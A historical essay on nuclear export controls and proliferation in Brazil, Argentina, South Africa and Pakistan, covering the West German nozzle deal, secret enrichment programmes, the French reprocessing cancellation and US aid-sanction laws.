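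Brazil wanted gas centrifuges, which West Germany had developed with Britain and the Netherlands in a consortium called Urenco. The British and Dutch vetoed the export. American officials also pressed West Germany to offer nozzle enrichment instead. That process was still being tested at a research centre in Karlsruhe, and its developers needed a large plant somewhere to make it commercial.

Peter Hermes, West Germany's chief negotiator, argued that the nozzle process was so inefficient that Brazil would find it difficult to misuse. West German officials also claimed that the uranium it produced would stay below 40% uranium-235, too little for a practical bomb. South Africa made weapons-grade uranium with a related process, which casts doubt on these reassurances.

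### The American attempts to stop the sale

In the spring of 1975 the United States tried to delay the agreement until the suppliers had met in London. West Germany replied that, given its nuclear industry's "legitimate interests", the agreement "should not be delayed any longer" (US State Department, *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State to the Embassy*). American negotiators still thought West Germany might wait for a meeting in late April if the invitations went out within days (US State Department, *Telegram 5604 From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*). The meeting took place, and West Germany signed two months later.

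Kissinger did not press much harder. According to Bandarra, Kissinger feared that France would step in if West Germany withdrew, and he wanted to keep Brazil as a strong regional ally. The Americans settled for better conditions, including a safeguards agreement between Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA.

As president-elect, Carter asked West Germany to give up its deal with Brazil, or at least to postpone it until the suppliers had agreed to stop exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants. Schmidt's ministers answered that West Germany had to honour its contracts, and suggested that a European consortium might run the reprocessing plant. In April 1977 the West German government went ahead with the export licences. Two months later it halted reprocessing exports, but only for new sales.

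Carter's officials also offered Brazil a guaranteed fuel supply if it would postpone enrichment and reprocessing indefinitely. Foreign Minister Antônio Azeredo da Silveira objected that Brazil would invest huge sums and still end up in a "permanent situation of dependence". After the events of 1974, he had some reason to distrust an American fuel guarantee. Government and opposition politicians both denounced the American pressure, which made it harder for any Brazilian leader to give way.

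The Netherlands got more from Brazil than Carter did because Brazil needed enriched uranium from Urenco until the nozzle plant worked, whereas Carter was asking Brazil to give up a contract it had already signed. The Dutch at first refused to authorise the supply unless Brazil joined the NPT. In 1978 the three Urenco governments settled for stricter control of plutonium, which Brazil would store at home under West German supervision, with British and Dutch access on request.

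### What West Germany actually built

On 23 February 1978, President Ernesto Geisel and his advisers met to discuss the agreement's delays and rising costs and their dissatisfaction with the nozzle process. According to the Wilson Center's summary of the meeting, Geisel and Silveira both accepted that Brazil might join the NPT if it had to do so to get centrifuges, even though it had refused to sign the treaty for a decade. The British and Dutch veto had apparently created some bargaining power over Brazil, although Brazil did not join the treaty until 1998.

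West German industry completed only one of the eight planned reactors, Angra 2, which began operating in 2000. Angra 3 was still unfinished decades after the agreement. Brazil never got the large reprocessing plant, but it did build a nozzle enrichment plant at Resende. Renata Dalaqua, who has studied the politics of enrichment in Brazil, cites an official Brazilian report of 1986 that put the cost at $280 million. The nozzle process never became commercially useful. American diplomacy had failed to stop the agreement, but cost and technical problems kept most of it from being carried out.

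### The parallel programme

In 1978 Brazil's military government began a second nuclear programme, without safeguards. *A Brief History of the Brazilian Nuclear Program* (Cirincione, 2004) describes three separate efforts. The Navy worked on centrifuges with IPEN, a nuclear research institute in São Paulo. The Army chose graphite reactors, which can produce plutonium. The Air Force studied enrichment with lasers and reportedly worked on weapon design. It also dug a 300-metre shaft at Cachimbo, in the Amazon, apparently for a nuclear test.

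Only the Navy succeeded. Its engineers completed their first centrifuge in 1981 and had nine by 1984, according to NTI. President José Sarney announced on 4 September 1987 that Brazil had enriched uranium. By the end of the decade the Navy had a laboratory plant at IPEN and the first part of an industrial one at Aramar, near Iperó.

The programme was less self-sufficient than its supporters claimed. Dalaqua notes that Brazil imported 200 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, from China and bought centrifuge parts abroad. The machines from the 1950s were obsolete by then, but they may have helped Brazilian engineers study the method. Suppliers could refuse to sell a complete centrifuge plant much more easily than they could stop a buyer from acquiring the parts and materials separately.

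It is uncertain how close Brazil came to a weapons programme. Cirincione finds no evidence of a programme dedicated to producing weapons. He writes that the armed forces agreed only on acquiring the option to build a bomb, which they justified internally as a "peaceful nuclear explosive". The Navy also wanted nuclear-powered submarines. The centrifuge plants could have made weapons-grade uranium, but outside experts do not think they did. The shaft at Cachimbo nevertheless suggests that some officers wanted more than submarine fuel.

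### How the "same type" clause applied to Brazil

IAEA safeguards covered the German nozzle plant but not the Navy's centrifuges. The difference comes from INFCIRC/237, the safeguards agreement that Brazil, West Germany and the IAEA signed on 26 February 1976. The full text is in the United Nations' *Treaty Series* (1984). The agreement contains an early version of the "same type" rule in the London guidelines, but words the rule more broadly than accounts of the Brazilian case usually suggest.

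Under Article 2, Brazil may not use a plant for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose if it designs, builds or operates that plant with "relevant technological information" from West Germany. This obligation applies whatever enrichment process the plant uses. It also covers information "in all forms in which such information can be transferred", whereas the London guidelines cover only technical data in physical form. The wording could therefore include what a Brazilian engineer learned during training in Germany. However, the government that transfers the information must designate it as relevant, and public information is exempt.

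Article 3 adds the twenty-year presumption also found in the London guidelines. The period starts when West Germany describes the transferred technology to the IAEA, and the presumption covers any Brazilian plant that uses "the same or essentially the same physical or chemical process".

The two articles, together with the rules on nuclear material, lead to different results for different plants:

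| Plant in Brazil | Does INFCIRC/237 require safeguards? |
|---|---|
| Nozzle plant supplied by West Germany | Yes |
| Brazilian copy of the nozzle plant within twenty years | Yes, by presumption |
| Centrifuge plant built with designated German information | Yes, but someone has to establish the link |
| Centrifuge plant built without German information | No, unless it handles safeguarded nuclear material |

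An engineer might learn in Germany how to handle uranium hexafluoride, which both nozzle and centrifuge plants use, and later join the Navy's project. If she applies designated German information there, Article 2 brings the centrifuge plant under the agreement. But the presumption does not help the IAEA, because a centrifuge and a nozzle are different processes. Under Article 6, Brazil itself must report the plant. If West Germany thinks Brazil should have reported it, West Germany must consult Brazil, and the two governments must tell the IAEA if they disagree. West Germany would first have to learn of the secret plant, and then show that the engineer's work there relied on designated information and not on general knowledge.

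After the parallel programme became public, German critics argued that Brazil had misused West German technology. Bandarra points out that the open and parallel programmes had separate institutions and budgets. This weakens the accusation, but staff or skills could still have moved between the programmes.

Safeguards also extended to any plant that held supplied nuclear material. The Navy therefore had to feed its centrifuges with uranium from outside the German deal, which may be one reason Brazil turned to China.

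Carter and his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, thought the 1976 safeguards could not stop Brazil from copying German plants unless the copies were also inspected. The safeguards text already required those inspections, but Brazil avoided them by building a plant that was not a copy of a German one.

The centrifuge veto had the awkward side effect of leaving the Navy's centrifuge plant outside the presumption. If Urenco had sold Brazil centrifuges under the same agreement, the presumption would have covered any other centrifuge plant that Brazil built in the next twenty years. But Brazil would also have had proven technology and trained staff much sooner, and inspectors would still have had to find a secret copy. On balance the veto seems defensible, because safeguards could reveal misuse of a declared plant but could not take away the knowledge that came with it.

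### Argentina and the Pilcaniyeu plant

Argentina had chosen power reactors that ran on natural uranium, partly to avoid depending on foreign enrichment. But it needed enriched uranium for research reactors, including one it was building for Peru. The United States had supplied this fuel until the 1978 law required full-scope safeguards, which Argentina refused.

On 18 November 1983 Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who headed the National Atomic Energy Commission, announced that Argentina had enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Engineers had been working in secret since 1978 at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The military government was about to hand over power to an elected president, Raúl Alfonsín. Castro Madero attributed the project to the American fuel cut-off and said the plant would serve peaceful purposes, making 20% enriched uranium for research reactors and slightly enriched uranium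 to get more energy from each load of fuel in the power reactors.

The explanation was plausible, since research reactors use such fuel and the plant's start date fits the American cut-off. But a diffusion plant is an expensive way to obtain the small quantities that research reactors need, and Argentina also bought enriched uranium from the Soviet Union and China in the early 1980s. Argentina had refused to join the NPT and claimed a right to peaceful nuclear explosions. The plant probably served as insurance against another cut-off and as a source of prestige, and it also kept a military option open. It performed poorly, producing only small amounts of low-enriched uranium before it stopped production in 1989.

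No "same type" clause applied to Pilcaniyeu, because no supplier had sold Argentina an enrichment plant. Other nuclear trade continued under facility safeguards. The IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 22 July 1977* covers a West German company's help with making reactor fuel. Around 1980, Argentina ordered a reactor from Kraftwerk Union and a heavy-water plant from the Swiss firm Sulzer. Canada, which had also wanted the reactor order, required full-scope safeguards. West Germany and Switzerland did not, and the London guidelines allowed both sales. American refusal pushed Argentina towards its own enrichment plant, while other suppliers protected it from most of the consequences of refusing inspection.

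### South Africa's enrichment process and its weapons

South Africa had large uranium deposits and began enrichment before anyone refused it fuel. Prime Minister John Vorster announced in July 1970 that its scientists had developed a new process. They spun a mixture of uranium hexafluoride and hydrogen by blowing it into a stationary tube at high speed. The process works on the same principle as the German nozzle but arranges the parts differently.

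This similarity led to a long dispute about foreign help. South African officials insisted that the process was their own. Bandarra describes informal talks with a West German minister in 1969 and a technology transfer from Karlsruhe in 1973, under the name of a "comparative study". West German licensors gave South Africa the enrichment technology in 1974. The West German company STEAG withdrew its money from the South African plant in March 1976, but the licence remained. On this evidence South Africa had access to German nozzle technology, but it is unclear from the licence how much of it was used in the finished plant. Vorster's 1970 announcement also came before the main transfers. South Africans most likely developed their own variant and used German knowledge to improve it or bring it to an industrial scale.

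South Africa's first enrichment plant, near Pretoria, produced highly enriched uranium from 1978. By then the United States had stopped sending fuel for SAFARI-1, the research reactor it had supplied. The United States had also contracted in 1974 to enrich uranium for Koeberg, a French-built power station near Cape Town, but under the 1978 law it would not deliver that fuel unless South Africa accepted full-scope safeguards. South Africa refused, bought fuel through dealers in Europe, and later made fuel for Koeberg in a second enrichment plant. The American refusal gave South Africa a civilian reason for the second plant, but cannot explain the first.

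South Africa also prepared a test site in the Kalahari desert. Soviet satellites detected it in 1977, and pressure from the Soviet Union, the United States and other governments led South Africa to abandon the site without a test. Its engineers then built six complete weapons using a simple gun design, which fires one piece of highly enriched uranium into another. Each weapon needed about 55 kg of it, roughly twice the IAEA's significant quantity. A more advanced design would have used less, but the simple one let South Africa rely on its weapons without testing them.

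### Argentina and Brazil agree to inspect each other

Elected civilians replaced the military governments in Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1985. The two countries had long been rivals, and each worried about what the other's military was doing. But they had also complained together about the NPT and American restrictions, and neither expected an attack from the other. In November 1985 Alfonsín and Sarney signed a joint declaration on nuclear policy. Each government told the other about its enrichment success before announcing it publicly. In 1987 Alfonsín showed Sarney the Pilcaniyeu plant, and the following year Sarney invited him to Aramar.

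President Fernando Collor de Mello ended Brazil's weapons option more openly. On 17 September 1990 he went to Cachimbo and threw two shovelfuls of lime into the test shaft. A week later he told the United Nations that Brazil rejected all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones, which no Brazilian president had done before.

In 1991 Brazil and Argentina created the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). It keeps accounts of all nuclear material in both countries, and each country's inspectors check the other's plants. That December the two governments and ABACC signed a full-scope safeguards agreement with the IAEA. For the first time, the Brazilian Navy's centrifuges and Argentina's enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu had to be open to international inspectors, whatever process they used and whoever had supplied the technology.

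Brazil and Argentina found ABACC easier to accept than the NPT because each country received the same rights over its neighbour that it granted in return. They had objected that the NPT imposed inspections on them but left the nuclear-weapon states free to keep their arsenals. Under ABACC, each country was also inspected by nationals of the other, which had the strongest interest in finding a violation.

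Brazil then joined the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, in May 1994 and the NPT in 1998, according to Cirincione. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1996, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The wider inspections had made safeguards under the old German agreement largely redundant, and a protocol of October 1998, listed with the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 26 February 1976*, suspended them.

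### South Africa's reversal

South Africa's reasons for having a bomb weakened in the late 1980s. The Cold War was ending, and a settlement in December 1988 called for Cuban troops to leave Angola and for Namibia to become independent of South Africa. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, wanted to end the country's isolation and negotiate a new political order. Some observers suspect that his government also did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a future government led by the African National Congress.

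De Klerk had the first enrichment plant closed in early 1990. Workers dismantled the six weapons and an unfinished seventh, and South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. De Klerk did not tell parliament about the weapons until 24 March 1993. IAEA inspectors then examined the records and former weapons sites and found no sign that South Africa had kept any part of the programme.

### The part that supply controls played

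Supply controls did not end any of the three programmes by themselves. In South Africa they were a small part of a wider isolation that included an arms embargo and economic sanctions. De Klerk could expect giving up the weapons to improve relations with other countries, but the change in South Africa's security and politics explains the timing better than any nuclear supply condition.

Controls probably mattered more in Argentina and Brazil. Both countries had unfinished West German reactors and needed foreign parts and credit. In 1990 West Germany announced that it would require full-scope safeguards for new nuclear exports, which gave both governments a practical reason to accept IAEA inspection the following year. But they had been opening their plants to each other since the 1980s, and Brazil's president, Fernando Collor, wanted to bring the armed forces under civilian control. The West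 German condition most likely hastened an agreement they already had reasons to make.

Another argument is that the controls caused the problem by pushing countries to build their own enrichment plants. This fits Argentina best, since its secret plant dates from the year of the American fuel cut-off. It fits Brazil in part, because the fuel dispute of 1974 and the centrifuge veto strengthened an ambition that went back to the 1950s. But *A Shortcut to Autonomy or a Path to Dependency* criticises Brazil for relying on imported technology without a coordinated plan that involved its own research centres. On that view, Brazil's difficulties came partly from its own choices, and foreign refusals were only one reason it turned to domestic enrichment. The argument hardly fits South Africa's first plant, which the government had announced years before the United States withheld any fuel.

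## Pakistan: a reprocessing plant refused, a centrifuge plant assembled from parts

Pakistan sought both plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. It openly ordered a reprocessing plant from France and accepted IAEA inspection of it, but France backed out in 1978. Meanwhile, Pakistani engineers were building a centrifuge plant from designs stolen in the Netherlands and parts bought from European firms. The London guidelines covered the French sale but did not cover most of the centrifuge parts.

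Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's leader, secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, the year after Pakistan lost a war with India. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), a collection of declassified documents, American intelligence apparently did not seriously consider this possibility until India's nuclear test in May 1974. That August, analysts predicted that Pakistan would have no weapon before 1980, and then only with "extensive foreign assistance". In December 1975 they moved the earliest date up to 1978, assuming that Pakistan would have a reprocessing plant.

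### The French contract

The plant's seller was Saint-Gobain, the French firm that also contracted with South Korea. *Franco-Pakistan Nuclear Deal (1976)*, a study published in Pakistan, dates a first contract to March 1973 and a second to 1974. The site was at Chashma.

Pakistan's civilian case for the plant was thin. The country's one power reactor, near Karachi, ran on natural uranium and did not need reprocessed fuel. In February 1976 Joseph Sisco of the State Department made this point to the Pakistani ambassador, Yaqub Khan, and asked Pakistan to postpone or cancel the purchase. He also objected to a heavy-water plant that Pakistan wanted from West Germany. *Telegram 40475 From the Department of State to the Embassy in Pakistan* (1976) records the ambassador's answer that Pakistan lacked fossil fuels and would need up to eight large reactors within a decade. That forecast supported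 building reactors but not reprocessing, since Pakistan could have bought fuel for them. A CIA study later found that the French plant was the right size to reprocess the Karachi reactor's fuel if Pakistan ran the reactor to make weapons-grade plutonium.

The safeguards on the sale were strict for their time. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976), Pakistan promised not to use the plant, or anything built with French reprocessing information, for any nuclear explosive. If the agreement lapsed and Pakistan then built a plant with French information, the agreement would come back into force at once. The agreement also presumed that any other Pakistani plant using solvent extraction, the standard reprocessing method, was a copy of the French one. France and Pakistan still had to agree how long this presumption would last. When the Americans complained about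 its length, the ambassador said that Pakistan would accept twenty years, but would say so only in a closed session of the IAEA's Board.

None of this applied to enrichment, so Pakistan could build a centrifuge plant without breaking its promises to France. Similarly, the Brazilian Navy's centrifuges fell outside the presumption in the West German agreement.

Henry Kissinger was more worried that Pakistan might repudiate the agreement. In March 1976 he asked the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, to help persuade Pakistan to cancel the sale, or at least to delay it. He argued that Pakistan was seeking a much larger capacity to make plutonium than South Korea had. Sauvagnargues refused on 16 March, according to the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*. He said the sale followed the guidelines agreed in London, that Washington had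 had almost a year to discuss it with Pakistan, and that the American campaign against French exports seemed "tendentious". He was right about the guidelines, which asked for restraint but did not forbid a sale. France and Pakistan signed their agreement the next day.

President Giscard d'Estaing defended the sale on American television that May, saying it had "all possible guarantees" against military use, as Dawn reported at the time. When France stopped new reprocessing exports in December, *French nuclear decision* (1976) in The Press noted that this would apparently not affect the contract with Pakistan.

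### How France got out

Early in 1977, France was already telling other governments in private that it was willing to cancel the deal, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), an archive's summary of a British file. But Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its election in March, and work at Chashma continued. By then Canada had ended nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan.

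The United States tried to persuade Pakistan to give up the contract in exchange for other benefits. In April 1977 Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, proposed that President Carter offer Bhutto fighter aircraft, economic aid, guaranteed reactor fuel and finance for a French power reactor. The package partly repeated an earlier offer by Kissinger. Carter's margin notes show that he doubted much of it, including the idea of paying for a French sale. Bhutto might not have accepted anyway, and on 5 July General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq overthrew him.

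As a compromise, France then suggested that Saint-Gobain alter the plant to produce a mixture of uranium and plutonium, which Pakistan could not use directly in a weapon. Zia turned this down, and the French concluded that he wanted a bomb. By the end of May 1978 Washington knew that Giscard had decided to cancel. Zia asked him to reconsider, without success, and Pakistan announced the cancellation on 23 August.

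Giscard's government would not confirm it publicly for fear of an attack from the Gaullists. André Jacomet, a French adviser on non-proliferation, hoped that sales of Mirage jets to Pakistan would answer the charge that France was losing business. A second National Security Archive collection (2011) also reports that two French civil engineers stayed at the site and kept Paris informed. France later agreed to pay compensation and told Pakistan that any new agreement would require full-scope safeguards, according to Nonproarchive's *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540* (2023).

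Saint-Gobain had already sent some technology, mostly blueprints, according to 1977 press reports, but no outsider has established how much. French officials soon heard that Pakistan intended to complete the plant "on its own" and had made inquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. Pakistan struggled to finish the plant, which one later account says the French had left as an "empty shell".

### Centrifuge designs from the Netherlands

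By the time France cancelled, Pakistan's enrichment programme was about three years old. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked at FDO, a Dutch laboratory with access to the Urenco consortium's centrifuge designs. According to an opinion article in Common Dreams (2007), he left within three years with plans for an advanced centrifuge and the names of firms that could supply equipment. He had written to Bhutto to offer his services, and he went home to start an enrichment laboratory.

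*Maintain Impediments* (Burr 2019) points out that the American, British, Dutch and West German governments had worked together since 1960 to keep centrifuge technology secret. They kept it from buyers that dealt openly, such as Brazil, but failed to keep it from one employee with access to the documents. Pakistan had bought nothing from Urenco, so it had made no promises, and the rule in the London guidelines on copied plants did not apply.

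The theft did not give Khan some of the improvements that the Dutch had made to keep their machines running reliably, so his team had to find its own solutions. Pakistan also lacked the industry to make many of the centrifuge parts and had to buy them abroad, which is where supplier controls might have worked.

American analysts were not looking for such purchases. In a 1974 estimate, they recognised that a country might build a secret centrifuge plant but thought it "highly unlikely" that the United States would see no sign of it. They did not consider that the signs might come too late. They had made a similar mistake in the early 1960s, when they expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium. In an April 1978 study, the CIA judged that even a crude Pakistani device was "probably many years away". The study did not cover enrichment, although Khan's buyers were already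 making good progress.

### The inverter orders

Inverters, electrical devices that change the frequency of a current, revealed the programme. Ordinary factories use them to control the speed of motors, and centrifuge plants also need them.

Pakistan bought inverters from the British operation of an American company, Emerson Electric. In 1977, British authorities discovered the purchase and an attempt to order more, according to a *New York Times* report summarised in Nonproarchive's *Pages 3-4 from FCO 96952* (2023). Other accounts date the discovery to 1978. Historians still do not know exactly when Britain told the United States, but they agree that the British acted too late to stop a first shipment. Pakistani engineers soon learned to copy the inverters.

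The exporter had not broken any nuclear export rule, because the trigger list covered complete centrifuges but not inverters or other dual-use parts. If a firm had sold Pakistan a complete centrifuge, Pakistan would have had to accept IAEA inspectors at the plant where it ran, but the sale of inverters required no safeguards. A buyer could therefore assemble the same centrifuge plant by buying such parts separately, without having to accept inspections.

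Nonproarchive's *Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113* (2023) summarises a Foreign Office view that Pakistan already had the technology to make inverters and that delay might be the best available outcome. Britain still decided to control inverter exports, without waiting for other suppliers. It announced the rule in the Department of Trade's journal and in November 1978 asked other governments to take "parallel steps". The British rule alone could not stop Pakistan from ordering inverters from another country. Nonproarchive's *Pages 44-45 from FCO 37/2114* (2023) describes the British aim as keeping Pakistan from finding another supplier without provoking it or unsettling the region.

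To persuade the others, Britain shared its assessment that the "piecemeal" orders pointed to a secret plant for producing weapons material outside international safeguards. Britain also admitted that the suppliers' rules had a "potentially serious loophole". Closing the loophole was slow because the Nuclear Suppliers Group had stopped meeting. Each government had to amend its own regulations one item at a time, after an official in another country had noticed the problem.

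### What the other suppliers answered

On 4 November 1978 the United States sent its own request to twelve governments in the Nuclear Suppliers Group, asking each for "vigilance and appropriate control" over exports. It told them that Pakistan was already designing an explosive device. The request dealt mainly with Chashma, because Washington feared that Pakistan would finish the reprocessing plant from parts as well, but it also mentioned the inverters.

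Most governments agreed that the problem was serious. Their replies to the American and British requests, as the National Security Archive reports them, nevertheless show how unevenly they were prepared to act:

| Government | Reply |
|---|---|
| West Germany | Doubted that Pakistan had such plans; called its own export controls "more than adequate" |
| Sweden | Worried that it would be hard to control goods that were not on the trigger list |
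| Netherlands | Fully cooperative, but concerned that developing countries would complain of discrimination |
| Spain | Agreed that suppliers had to "block all loopholes" |
| Canada and Japan | Surprised that Pakistan would try to finish Chashma, or even that it had a weapons programme |
| Belgium | A diplomat thought that Pakistan was unlikely to scrap the programme voluntarily |

Sweden's difficulty was real. Officials can refuse a licence for a listed item by pointing to the list, but to stop an ordinary industrial product they have to show that the particular buyer will misuse it. The evidence was often secret intelligence, which the CIA was reluctant to share because Pakistan might work out how much the agency knew. British diplomats suspected that Sweden would not extend its controls without more specific information than they could give.

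West Germany mattered most, because Pakistan had already bought a lot of dual-use equipment there. Jacomet had warned the Americans that West Germany and Italy would be the "most dangerous" problem. The West German diplomat who received the American request to stop exports seemed at least as worried about headlines announcing a boycott of Pakistan. The United States had to ask repeatedly before West Germany stopped exports of inverters and several other items.

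The two governments also had to decide which countries not to approach. Britain had listed Israel, South Korea and Taiwan among the countries that made or could make inverters, but the State Department did not approach them because some might refuse to help or might tip off Pakistan. Britain opposed approaching the Soviet Union because it was unsure whether Moscow cared more about non-proliferation or about its relations with Pakistan. The State Department also believed that China would not help Pakistan get the bomb, but according to press reports published in 2009, China had begun giving Pakistan nuclear assistance in 1976.

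By August 1981 the United States had made about 300 such requests. In a secret report that month, Richard Williamson of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency explained that they were meant to cut Pakistan off from the industries of more advanced countries, so that it would have to make parts itself and lose time. He did not expect the requests to stop the programme.

### The Symington, Glenn and Pressler amendments

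The United States could also penalise Pakistan directly. Between 1976 and 1985 Congress tied American aid to the recipient's nuclear conduct through three amendments, named after Senators Stuart Symington, John Glenn and Larry Pressler.

| Law | Trigger | Penalty | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symington (1976, revised 1977) | A country supplies or receives enrichment equipment, material or technology, and the recipient has not accepted full-scope safeguards | No economic or military aid | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm vital US interests, and that he has reliable assurances that the country will not develop nuclear weapons |
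| Glenn (1977) | A country supplies or receives reprocessing equipment, material or technology, even under safeguards, or a country without nuclear weapons explodes a nuclear device | No economic or military aid | The president certifies that a cut-off would seriously harm non-proliferation or otherwise endanger US security |
| Pressler (1985) | The president does not certify, each year, that Pakistan has no nuclear explosive device and that aid will significantly reduce the risk of its getting one | No aid and no US arms sales to Pakistan | None |

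The first two laws made a purchase enough to end aid, long before the buyer could have a bomb. The Glenn amendment covered the French plant even though the IAEA would have inspected it, so Congress had set a stricter standard for Pakistan's imports than the suppliers had in London. The Pressler amendment applied only to Pakistan and ended aid at a much later stage, once the country possessed a nuclear device.

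The executive branch was reluctant to apply these laws. In June 1977, after the press reported French deliveries, State Department officials argued that an aid ban did not yet apply because they were still trying to stop the sale. Christopher wondered whether this argument was persuasive, or whether the officials were asking Congress for forbearance or inviting trouble. In September the administration cut off development aid without a formal announcement.

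### From cut-off to waiver

On 2 October 1978, after France had cancelled the reprocessing plant, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told Pakistan that American aid could resume. He said this assumed Pakistan had "no intention of developing a nuclear capability". Washington was ready to approve projects worth $37 million and to commit $40 million in food aid. Four days later, Joseph Nye of the State Department told Senator Glenn that Pakistan appeared to be trying to acquire centrifuges.

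By January 1979 the evidence was much stronger. The American ambassador, Arthur Hummel, apparently showed Zia satellite photographs of the enrichment plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad. Zia called the information "absolutely ridiculous" and invited American experts to look anywhere they liked. Taiwan had accepted such visits two years earlier, but Pakistan's foreign ministry later refused to let the experts in, saying that India did not allow inspection either.

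American officials all agreed that cutting off aid to Pakistan under the Symington amendment would complicate the American position in the Persian Gulf region and would not advance non-proliferation, according to a January memorandum published by the National Security Archive. Iran was in revolution, and Communists had taken power in Afghanistan. But at a White House meeting in March, Stansfield Turner, the director of central intelligence, said that the evidence clearly met the amendment's test (Rathjens 1979, *PRC Meeting, March 9, 1979*). The officials then argued over whether the law took effect automatically or required a formal finding by the secretary of state, because the aid agency was about to sign two contracts.

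The department's lawyer concluded that the law barred new aid commitments but not payments under old ones. On 6 April 1979 the United States announced that it had suspended aid. Zia's government had hanged Bhutto two days earlier despite foreign appeals for clemency.

The suspension did not change Pakistan's course, as Hummel had predicted. He thought supplier controls could only "buy time" and that Pakistan would give up the bomb only in return for a guarantee of its security against India. Two assistant secretaries of state proposed a $290 million package of military and economic aid, followed by talks between India and Pakistan. Their superiors rejected the proposal, partly because Congress was unlikely to fund aid to a country that was plainly building a bomb. Hummel then offered to restore aid if Pakistan kept enrichment to a research scale and put its reprocessing work under safeguards.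 The Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, rejected a joint agreement with Pakistan and said that if he found Pakistan ready to test a bomb, he would act at once "to smash it".

The allies did not want to go further either. In November 1979 Gerard Smith, Carter's envoy on non-proliferation, asked Britain, France, West Germany and the Netherlands to warn Pakistan against a nuclear test, but found "little enthusiasm". The French replied that they had done enough by cancelling the Chashma reprocessing plant.

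A month later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a base for resistance to it. Carter offered $400 million in aid, which Zia dismissed as "peanuts". Carter's administration also sought an exemption from the aid bans that would last as long as Pakistan did not test a weapon. By April 1980, according to the CIA, officials in Islamabad believed that the United States had become "reconciled" to their programme.

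Congress granted the exemption in 1981, under President Ronald Reagan. It lasted until the autumn of 1987, and aid would stop if Pakistan tested a weapon. Buying enrichment equipment had been enough to end aid in 1979, but from 1981 Pakistan could keep buying it and running Kahuta without losing aid. The administration still objected. In July 1982, after intelligence agencies noticed an increase in Pakistan's purchases, Reagan sent the former CIA deputy director Vernon Walters to see Zia in secret. The Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program* also points to a worry that publicity about the purchases could endanger the aid.

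The Pressler amendment of 1985 made this bargain more explicit. Aid could continue if the president signed the annual certificate, which Reagan and then George Bush did through 1989. In 1987 American authorities arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian, for trying to export restricted material to the Pakistani programme. The exemption was due to expire that autumn. The National Security Archive writes that the White House "successfully finessed" the case so that aid could continue.

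By then the certificates depended on a narrow reading of the word "possess", under which a government with all the parts of a bomb could say it didn't possess one as long as nobody had put them together. The physicist David Albright, whose book on the Khan network the National Security Archive cites, writes that Pakistan had enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon by 1983 and that over the next two years it tested a device without nuclear material to see whether the components worked.

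Bush declined to certify in October 1990, and aid and arms deliveries stopped, including F-16 fighters that Pakistan had ordered. American officials thought that Pakistan had taken further steps towards a usable weapon that year, and this new evidence may have influenced the decision. But Washington had tolerated a good deal of evidence during the Soviet war in Afghanistan, so the withdrawal of Soviet troops in February 1989 very likely influenced it too.

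### How much the controls slowed Pakistan

The plutonium route took far longer than American officials had feared. In early 1979 they estimated that Pakistan could have enough plutonium for one device by 1982, but the country's first reactor for producing plutonium outside safeguards, at Khushab, began operating only in the late 1990s. France's withdrawal was probably the main reason, since Pakistan lost the plant and the engineers who knew how to finish it. But some of the delay may reflect Pakistan's own priorities, because it needed plutonium less once enrichment was working.

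The effect on enrichment is harder to measure. Williamson called the American requests "relatively successful", especially against the enrichment programme. The requests stopped shipments of centrifuge parts from France and Switzerland, although 1,000 of the French parts had already gone through. His agency had helped run the campaign, so his verdict should be discounted somewhat. The CIA was less optimistic in January 1979, writing that export controls could only "marginally complicate" the programme because Pakistan had probably acquired all the critical technology.

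The dates alone don't show whether the controls slowed Pakistan. In March 1979 American intelligence estimated that Pakistan could have enough highly enriched uranium to test a weapon by 1983, but thought 1984 more likely. If Albright is right about 1983, Pakistan met the earlier date despite hundreds of requests to its suppliers. But the estimate may have allowed for some controls, and Pakistan might have finished sooner without them. Every part that it had to copy, or replace with a worse one, took money and engineers' time. The controls probably made Kahuta slower and more expensive to build, but any estimate of the delay in years would be a guess.

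Historians also disagree about whether anyone could have stopped the programme. Several books on Khan argue that governments missed chances in the mid-to-late 1970s. The Dutch probably had the best one in 1975, when they already suspected him of spying. In its 2011 collection, the National Security Archive judges the British approach of November 1978 "too little, too late". The journalist Mark Hibbs, by contrast, reviewed some of these books under the title "Mission Unstoppable". *The United Kingdom, the United States, and Nuclear Proliferation in South Asia* (Craig 2014) follows British and American efforts "to halt or retard" the programme until those efforts declined in 1979 and 1980. An arrest in 1975 would plausibly have done more than any later addition to an export list, because it would have kept the designs and the supplier contacts out of Pakistan. But it would not have removed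 Pakistan's fear of India, and China might still have helped.

Unlike South Korea and Taiwan, Pakistan did not give way. It too needed foreign goods, and France eventually refused to sell it the reprocessing plant. But outsiders discovered the enrichment programme late, many firms were still free to sell centrifuge parts, and Zia would not admit American inspectors. Pakistan also wanted American protection, but after 1979 the United States was unwilling to withhold help over the nuclear programme.

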